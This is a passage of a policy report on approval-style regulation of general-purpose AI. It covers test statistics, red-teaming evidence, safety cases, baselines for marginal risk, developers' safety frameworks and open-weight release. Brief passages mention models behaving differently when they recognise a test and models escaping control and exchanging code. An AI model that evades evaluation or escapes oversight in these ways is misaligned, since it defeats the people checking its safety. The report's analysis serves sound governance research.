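They also doubt that regulators could monitor developers closely enough or enforce their rules. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no comparable oversight. A developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres might notice.

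Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless defend parts of the approach. A veto gives a firm reason to run more tests, and to run them the way the regulator wants. A firm that expects to bring many more products to the same regulator also has reason to behave well. This should apply strongly to AI developers, since they release new models so often. Drug regulation also began without good tests. The federal drug law of 1906 gave regulators no power to block a new drug, and they gained a veto only in the 1930s, as pharmacology and trial methods were improving. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could similarly build the knowledge that an approval system needs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual plan, the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

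### Why general chatbots escape medical-device review

FDA already reviews some AI products as medical devices. Under American law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot is even less tied to medicine, because its maker offers it for almost any use. As long as FDA relies on the purposes that makers declare, these products stay outside device review, no matter how many people ask them about symptoms.

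According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an opinion piece by two students at Harvard, FDA can consider not only a product's declared purpose but also its design, how its maker distributes it, and what the maker knows about how customers use it. The piece argues that ChatGPT Health is already a device because OpenAI knows that people ask for medical advice and has not built in enough restrictions to stop them from using it for diagnosis. But if a lack of restrictions were enough to show medical intent, nearly every general chatbot would be a medical device. FDA would then have to review products whose medical uses are a small part of what they do, or developers would have to make them refuse many harmless questions.

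In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Its main idea is what FDA calls "competency assessment". DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) uses the idea's nickname, which comes from the exams that doctors take. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every case she will meet, so they test her on a sample and then watch her work under supervision. FDA is considering something similar for devices that can receive an unlimited variety of questions.

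A device would first go through benchmarking, a large number of standard tests without patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists ten abilities these tests might cover, including recognising an emergency, calculating a dose, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. A device would fail if it sent everybody to the emergency department or reassured people who needed to go.

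The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might test the device on old patient records, run it silently alongside real care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to grade its answers, or conduct a full study with patients. FDA would expect more evidence from devices that act with less supervision or whose errors could do more harm. One possible pass mark is the performance of the median clinician.

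For makers of medical AI, the exam could replace an impossible demand to test every input with a feasible one. It would apply to the finished device, and the developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give FDA confidential information for device makers to cite. The exam would not bring general chatbots under review. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA says that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper also leaves open which AI functions count as devices.

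The idea therefore still depends on intended use, and a general chatbot would need an exam for every kind of work people give it. FDA has not said how many cases an exam should contain and has asked the public for advice. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device-regulation specialist Lenz (2026) identifies sample size as a main difficulty with the proposed studies. Experience with such products is scarce. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites one with a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function that FDA cleared in December 2025.

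### What "effective" could mean

Drug law also requires proof that a product works. A reviewer of a general-purpose system could require the developer to name tasks, such as answering questions about medicines, writing software and summarising contracts, and to show in controlled comparisons that people do each one better with the system than without it.

One argument for requiring evidence of effectiveness is that a reviewer cannot weigh a system's benefits against its risks without it. She would have to apply the same safety limit to a system that helps doctors find tumours early and to one that writes birthday poems. An ineffective product can also do harm by replacing something that works, as Justice Marshall observed about drugs. Someone who gets a vague answer from a chatbot, harmless in itself, may put off seeing a doctor, and a test that counted only dangerous answers would miss this.

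The case for omitting an efficacy test is that users can often judge the results themselves. Learning whether a drug helped takes a controlled trial, but people who ask a chatbot to draft an email can see at once whether the draft is good, and will stop using the chatbot if it isn't. Tobacco law also has no efficacy test.

Named tasks also cover only a small part of what a general-purpose system does. If the reviewer approves it for 20 tasks, she must either forbid all other uses, which is hardly possible with a chatbot that accepts any text, or let people use it for thousands of untested tasks. A developer could also pick its tasks after seeing the results. If a useless system has a 1 in 40 chance of looking good on any one task, a developer that tries 40 independent tasks has a 64 percent chance of at least one false success. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to make developers name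 their tasks before testing, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial.

These arguments apply to different uses. An efficacy test is worthwhile for tasks where users cannot check an answer and a wrong one could hurt them, but it adds little where they can easily judge the result. FDA's discussion paper similarly suggests that a function may carry more risk if it serves patients, who usually cannot check its output. A reviewer could therefore require proof of efficacy for products that companies sell for such tasks, but not for the underlying model. People would still use general chatbots for the same tasks without proof of efficacy, so this compromise leaves the same gap as relying on intended use.

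### How much clean tests prove

Developers test safety largely by giving a model many prompts and counting its harmful responses. If it produces none, the test limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be but does not show that the rate is zero.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

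(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0001). A system with a failure rate that high would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

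Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight public test suites could establish. Passing every test in AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, only rules out failure rates above 1 in 174. The largest suite had 2,100 prompts, enough to rule out rates above 1 in 701. That is useful evidence about common failures, but not enough for rare ones in a product with millions of users. Suppose people ask an assistant ten million questions a year about drug doses, and every wrong answer injures someone. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause 1,000 injuries a year. To show that injuries would not exceed 200, the developer would have to rule out rates above 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 trials without a failure.

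The upper limit does not settle whether to release the model, so Kaur adds a decision threshold. The reviewer considers two possibilities: the model is unsafe and fails at rate *p*, or it is acceptable and fails at some lower rate *rp*. After a clean run, she multiplies her earlier odds that the model is unsafe by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The reviewer approves the model if the new odds that it is unsafe are low enough, given how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the reviewer starts with even odds, so the clean run must reduce the odds a hundredfold. A reviewer who started with a 1 in 5 chance that the model was unsafe would need a 25-fold reduction.

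To reduce the odds that a model is unsafe a hundredfold, Kaur calculates that the developer needs 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are about twice those from the plain formula, which gives about 460, 4,600 and 46,000 when its 5 percent is changed to 1 percent. The plain formula would be right if acceptable models never failed, but Kaur assumes that they fail half as often as unsafe ones (*r* = 0.5). After 46,000 trials, a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of a clean record, and a model that fails half as often has a 10 percent chance. A clean record is therefore ten times as likely from the acceptable model, so it reduces the odds only tenfold. With twice as many trials, the chances become 0.01 percent and 1 percent, and the odds fall a hundredfold.

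Under the same assumption, a clean record is a poor condition for approval. A reviewer who required no failures in 92,097 trials would reject 99 percent of acceptable models. She could allow some failures, but under Kaur's formula each one roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. An acceptable model would fail four or five times on average in that many trials, and four failures would leave only about a sixfold reduction in those odds. The developer would need about 300,000 trials for an acceptable model's average result, 15 failures, to give the full hundredfold reduction.

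All these sample sizes assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others too. If 30,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 8,800 independent prompts under the standard correction in Kaur.

Test prompts must also resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared two popular test suites with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show that the suites are bad at imitating deliberate attackers, whose prompts are rare in ordinary use. But without evidence that the tests resemble real use, we can't infer from a model's passing all of them any upper limit on how often it will fail its users.

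Skilled testers can learn more from far fewer trials. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative rates, that a red team can make 90 percent of unsafe models misbehave but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. If three such teams fail independently, the odds fall by a factor of 729. But if a team can also make 85 percent of acceptable models misbehave, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Developers can measure how well a red team detects danger by having it attack a model they know is dangerous. According to Kaur, they often build such models but almost never report the team's success rate against them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make a red team's failure weaker evidence of safety than these calculations imply.

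### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Testing a model's answers cannot show what people would manage to do with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial, like those drug companies run, to see whether language models help novices with laboratory work that someone could misuse (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet without language models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.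 The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data show no sign that the models helped people finish, but they are also compatible with the models making success 2.6 times as likely.

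The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results leaned towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on average. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

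A developer that had to prove safety could not rely on this result, even for the models in the trial. It would have to show that any increase in success was below some limit, which takes many more participants than looking for a large effect. Suppose the limit were a 50 percent increase. If 6.6 percent of people succeeded with or without the models, a standard approximation suggests that a trial would need about 2,700 participants to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase that large.

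The result is even weaker evidence about later models. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial, but a new model is a different product that may lack its predecessor's weaknesses. The models in the trial often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and a model that made fewer might help more. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make substantially fewer of these errors and that novices are likely to become better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

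The same trial would have tested the efficacy of these models as laboratory assistants for students, had anyone wanted to sell them for that purpose, and the models would have failed. The ability that makes a model useful to an honest beginner can also make it dangerous when used by someone who intends harm, so evidence of efficacy in such a field may also be evidence of risk.

### Building a safety case

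A developer has to show that its test results, red-team reports and trials together justify approving the system. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts: a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim.

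Here is a short example with invented figures. A developer claims that version 4 of its assistant, available only through the developer's own app, will cause fewer than 200 serious injuries in the next year. The developer argues that such injuries can come from three sources, and that reasonable estimates for the three add up to 170. To be cautious, it assumes that every wrong answer of the listed kinds injures someone.

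| Source of injury | Use per year | Evidence | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about medicines | 10 million questions | 300,000 clean trials, so at most 1 failure in 100,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers about wiring and repairs | 5 million questions | 250,000 clean trials, so at most 1 failure in about 83,000 | 60 |
| Help with a major attack | Unknown | Failed red-team attempts, plus an expert's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that injures 100,000 people | 10 |

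This format makes it easy for a reviewer to find and challenge the assumptions. She can ask, for example, whether the trials were independent or where the expert's estimate came from.

The argument depends most on the assumption that there are only three sources of injury. People use a general-purpose assistant in so many ways that hundreds of rare mistakes could each injure too few people to attract attention. If 200 other kinds of mistake each injured one person a year, the total would rise from 170 to 370. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that developers of frontier AI must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

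A longer list requires much more testing. Suppose that people ask ten million risky questions a year and the developer must show that they lead to no more than 200 injuries. If all the questions concern one subject, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 150,000 clean trials. Now suppose that the questions are divided equally among 100 subjects, and the developer must show that each subject leads to no more than two injuries. If the developer tested each limit at 95 percent confidence, some of the 100 results would probably be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, the developer needs about 99.95 percent confidence in each, which takes about 380,000 clean trials per subject, or 38 million altogether.

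The developer could avoid this by drawing 150,000 questions at random from real use, which would cover each subject in proportion to how often people ask about it. But a new product has no real use to draw from, although an older version's might be similar enough. Someone would also have to grade 150,000 answers. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper leaves room for a language model to do such grading if it is as independent as a human expert would have to be. A random sample would also almost certainly miss attackers, because there are so few of them.

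More testing would do little to make the estimate for a major attack more reliable, because it depends on a 1 in 10,000 chance that no experiment has measured. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the expected number of injuries from attacks would be 200 instead of 10, and the case would fail. The red team's failure is some evidence that the model would not help an attacker, but it doesn't show how many people will try, what other resources they will have, or how many people they would hurt.

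Lee and colleagues explain why these problems are less severe in traditional engineering. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification, know how its components behave, and can work through how each might fail. Developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after release. A company that builds on another firm's model also runs the risk that the firm will update the model without notice, so that the safety case describes a system no longer in use.

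Some developers avoid estimating total harm by claiming only that a new system is no more dangerous than an existing system or the people who now do the work. Lee and colleagues observe that AI safety cases often make this comparison because evaluators lack a reliable standard of correct behaviour, and that many of the existing systems were never certified as safe.

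## Choosing what the new system is compared with

A developer that claims its system adds little risk has to say what baseline it is using. Suppose reviewers test whether novices can complete a hazardous laboratory task, and 12 percent succeed with help from a new model. The table uses invented success rates to show how much the model appears to add compared with each of six baselines.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Apparent effect of the new model |
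|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet | 5% | +7 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 6% | +6 points |
| The developer's previous model | 10% | +2 points |
| The riskiest competing model | 11% | +1 point |
| Help from a human expert | 40% | −28 points |
| Models expected within six months | 13% | −1 point |

The last column shows uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. The rows differ only in those other means, which are the baseline. A developer that picks the baseline after seeing the results could report a large increase in danger, a tiny one or a decrease without stating a false number. To prevent this, the reviewer has to set the baseline before testing starts.

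### What each baseline is good for

Comparing the new system with a control group that has no AI shows what AI has added in total. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made this comparison in their laboratory trial with novices. It doesn't show what one more release would change, because people who want to do harm can already use earlier models. A developer can also make the uplift look smaller by giving the control group better help than most people have, such as an instructor who answers questions.

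A fixed past year works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, uses one for new chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because the year stays fixed, every later increase in risk counts towards the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that a fixed year ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. It could also hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A stable baseline can still be dangerous. Tobacco law's shortcut for "substantially equivalent" products compares them with what was on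 sale in February 2007, including ordinary cigarettes. A developer with a say in the choice of year would benefit from one just after a dangerous model came out, because that model's risk would be part of the baseline.

The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to use, since the developer has full access to both models. It is good for catching an update that makes a model worse in some respect. But the baseline changes with every release, so a developer can split one large increase in risk into several small ones.

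Competitors' models matter most for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever available model helps most. But the developer usually cannot inspect these models closely, and it benefits from overrating their abilities and underrating their safeguards.

Human performance is a suitable baseline for a system that takes over a job, which is why FDA's discussion paper suggests the median clinician as a possible pass mark. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for comparing a system with the process it replaces when the correct answers are not available, for example because outcomes are known only later. The developer still has to choose which humans to use, and a tired trainee is easier to beat than a rested specialist. For misuse, a human baseline can be badly misleading. The new model in the table looks harmless compared with an expert, but anyone can use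 a chatbot, while few people with bad intentions can hire an expert.

A reviewer who wants to know what her decision will change should in principle compare the new model with those that will soon exist anyway. If a rival will release an equivalent model in six months, refusing this one affects only those six months. But this comparison relies on a forecast, and the developer benefits from predicting that its rivals will be fast and careless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which would make the forecast come true.

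The same paper recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, whatever the baseline. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which type they use. They worry most about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each new model can then look acceptable while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable.

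An invented rule shows how quickly this can happen. The rule allows each release to be up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available, and every developer uses the full allowance. After *n* releases, the riskiest model is 1.1ⁿ times as risky as the original. The table compares this rule with a fixed limit of 1.5 times the original risk.

| Release | Risk (original = 100) | 10 percent rule | Fixed limit of 150 |
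|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | passes | passes |
| Fourth | 146 | passes | passes |
| Fifth | 161 | passes | fails |
| Tenth | 259 | passes | fails |

Ten releases that each pass the 10 percent rule raise the risk to about 2.6 times the original. The fixed limit of 150 blocks the fifth release, but progress can continue because developers can still release models at or below that limit.

The 10 percent rule does not limit how quickly risk can rise. One developer with one release a year would take ten years to reach 259, but five developers with two releases a year each would reach it in one. A developer that wants a 20 percent increase, which the rule forbids in a single release, can release two models in a row that each add about 9.5 percent. Because the allowance is a percentage, it also grows, from 10 points of risk for the first release to 24 for the tenth.

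The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues add that risk could rise undetected across the industry. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A reviewer could apply the first recommendation by asking the developer for both figures. In the table of laboratory results, these are the 7 points of risk that AI has added in total and the 1 point that the developer's own model adds beyond that of the riskiest competitor.

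The EU's Code of Practice, which reduces the work required for a model similar to one already judged safe, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The reduction is sensible because a full assessment of a nearly identical model would mostly repeat the last one, but small increases in risk can add up over a series of models. Suppose a model counts as similar if it is at most 5 percent riskier than the model it is compared with. If each model that passes this way can serve as the reference for the next, the tenth to pass could be 63 percent riskier than the original, fully assessed model. To prevent this, a reviewer can require every reference model to have been fully assessed.

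### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, examined how developers use each other's models as baselines. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks. At least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The table gives the wording of five of these six as of that date. Anthropic's wording has since changed.

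| Company | How competitors' models enter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability without comparable ones | OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security | None comparable to OpenAI's |
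| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | Unclear how Meta applies this |
| Microsoft | It considers uplift "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models | One part of a broader assessment |
| Amazon | It looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear whether "tools" includes other AI models |

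OpenAI's clause lets the company protect a model less while still accepting that the model is dangerous. Meta's clause affects whether a model counts as critical at all. If an available model could already enable an attack, a second model that could enable the same attack would not meet Meta's definition, because the attack could occur without the second model.

OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its framework after the breach.

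Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to keep standards from falling. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. If AI companies match the weakest safeguards in the market, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would still let it lower its safeguards to just above the worst.

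A stated limit on total risk would help outsiders see when this had gone too far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### When lower safeguards leave total risk unchanged

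OpenAI's clause assumes that if a dangerous model is already available, protecting a similar one more strictly achieves little. Williams and colleagues argue that to rely on this reasoning, a company would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.

The first is hard to establish even for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter protections, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some secret and outsiders cannot see them all by using the model.

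Whether total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. Some attackers may know only the more famous product, or find an open-weight model too difficult to run. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

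For accidents, the argument mostly fails. Suppose company A has 8 million users and weak safeguards, and its chatbot seriously injures 50 people per million users each year, or 400 in total. Company B has 12 million users and better safeguards, and its chatbot injures 10 per million, or 120 in total. If B lowers its safeguards to A's level, its injuries rise to 600 and the combined total rises from 520 to 1,000. B's users are then no worse off than A's, but 12 million more people face the higher risk.

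Loss of human control over a model works more like an accident than like misuse. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not meet that standard, whatever its competitors did. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

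The 24 February version dropped the implied commitment to pause. It also changed the default for future safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had planned strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now plans weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the safeguards already in place.

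Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Otherwise the policy does not require this delay, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

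Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, though its policy had always allowed it to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

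The new policy makes this reasoning more visible. If Anthropic partly justifies going ahead despite high industry-wide risk by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain the comparison and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

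Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but later warmed to it. They think an honest account of Anthropic's constraints is better than a promise it would not keep, and that the old footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. But they also expect that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and still defends deployment would provoke less public reaction than a pause. They welcome a clause that instead uses competitors to raise the standard, under which Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

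The argument against a developer pausing alone is weaker if its competitors also hold back. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was pausing some internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show what other developers will do. But it would have been wrong to use a baseline in which OpenAI released its strongest model as soon as it could.

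### Open-weight models and the value of delay

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People who have a copy can also train the model further to weaken its safeguards. An open-weight model therefore stays permanently in the baseline that later systems are compared with. A reviewer who approves one by mistake cannot reverse the decision, so she has reason to demand stronger evidence than she would for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw or add safeguards to after release.

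Once an open-weight model is released, some precautions for other models lose their purpose. A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if he can download a more capable model for free. Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as allowing developers to compare a model with open ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They find it less clear whether the Code allows comparisons with competitors for other safeguards, such as those against harmful answers.

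A developer might also argue that refusing its closed model would change little, because an open-weight model will soon match it. The strength of this argument depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose that misuse of the closed model would cause *h* serious injuries a month, and that an equally harmful open-weight model will arrive after *T* months whatever the reviewer decides. Refusal then prevents about *h* × *T* injuries. If *h* were 20, for example, refusal would prevent about 120 injuries with a six-month lag and 20 with a one-month lag, so a shorter lag reduces the benefit of refusal but doesn't eliminate it.

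The true effect could be larger. If developers of open-weight models learn from the closed model, for example by training on its answers, keeping it off the market would lengthen the lag. Defenders could also use the extra months to repair software that the model would have helped criminals attack. But if attackers already have a nearly equivalent model, *h* is small and so is the benefit of refusing approval. The lag measured on general tests may also be shorter or longer than the lag on a particular dangerous skill.

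The calculation assumes that the open-weight model will inevitably arrive. If the same reviewer can also refuse that model, the protection lasts as long as both refusals stand.

### Who may treat other developers' risks as given

Even if all the comparisons in this section are accurate, developers can use them to excuse a total risk that nobody would accept. Suppose that each of ten developers independently has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that several catastrophes would be no worse than one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If one developer withdrew, it would be 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by only about one percentage point.

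A developer's marginal risk understates its part in the danger most when the total danger is high, and much less when each developer's risk is low. If each of ten developers had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6 percent, and one developer's withdrawal would lower it by 0.9 percentage points, close to a tenth of the total.

Williams and colleagues give a parallel from the law. A worker works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, because the other mines would still have made him ill. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable anyway.

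Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that a refusal that doesn't change the risk protects nobody and deprives people of any good the model would have done. This is right when attackers already have an equally capable model that nobody can recall, can use it as easily as the new one, and would gain nothing from having both. It is wrong when harm grows with the number of users or systems, or when one developer's restraint would lead others to hold back. It also doesn't apply to the ten developers, because each withdrawal would slightly reduce the risk. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, a single withdrawal would prevent about 1,200 expected deaths.

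The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A company has little control over its rivals, so it has some reason to treat their conduct as given. Anthropic's policy accordingly defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a regulator with authority over all ten developers can avoid those risks by refusing all ten models. If she compared each model with a baseline that included the other nine, she could approve them all because each added little to a danger she could have prevented. Her baseline should include only the systems she cannot stop, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded and foreign models outside her authority.

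## Estimating what a release does to the whole population

Without the new AI system, some of its users would have stayed with an older system, some would have gone to a professional, and some would have done nothing. A release can therefore make one group safer and another less safe. To apply the population-risk standard, a reviewer has to estimate the change in risk for each group and add up the results.

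### The calculation

For each group *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of people who start using the new system, *aᵢ* their risk with it, and *bᵢ* their risk with whatever they would otherwise use. Let *N* be the change in harm to people who don't use the system. The change in total harm, *R*₁ − *R*₀, is then:

*R*₁ − *R*₀ = Σ *nᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) + *N*

The table gives an invented example, with risks in deaths per million users a year and no change in harm to non-users.

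| What users would otherwise use | People | Risk otherwise | Risk with the new system | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older system | 6 million | 30 | 20 | −60 |
| A professional | 1 million | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Nothing | 3 million | 15 | 20 | +15 |
| Total | 10 million | | | −35 |

Deaths fall by 35 a year, so the release passes the net-reduction test, even though it raises the risk for four million of the ten million users.

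Now suppose that 15 million people, instead of three million, would otherwise have used nothing. They add 75 deaths instead of 15, so the total changes from 35 fewer deaths to 25 more, even though the system is as safe as before. The break-even point is ten million such people, and an advertising campaign that attracted enough of them could make a release fail that would otherwise have passed. A developer that knew its system's death rate precisely therefore still couldn't say whether the release would pass until it knew who was going to use it.

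The example assumes that the new system is equally risky for everyone, which is unlikely. People who see a professional often have more serious problems than people who don't. If the new system's rate for them were 60 instead of 20, that row would add 50 deaths instead of 10, and the release would cause five more deaths overall. The example also assumes that people switch completely. Someone who uses a chatbot between appointments with a doctor has a different risk from someone who stops seeing the doctor, and belongs in a separate row. Harm to non-users can matter just as much. If criminals used the new system in ways that killed 40 more people a year, the original estimate of 35 fewer deaths would become five more deaths.

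A randomized trial could in principle measure the change among users directly. The developer would give some people access, make others wait, and count the deaths in both groups. The people waiting would keep using whatever they would otherwise have used, so nobody would need to ask what that was. But deaths are too rare for this to work in the example. The ten million users would have an average risk of 23.5 deaths per million without the new system and 20 with it. A trial would need about 28 million people in each group, several times more than the system has users, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference within a year. A reviewer would have to study more common harms, such as hospital visits, or estimate the risks and the substitution separately.

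### Smokers who switch and teenagers who start

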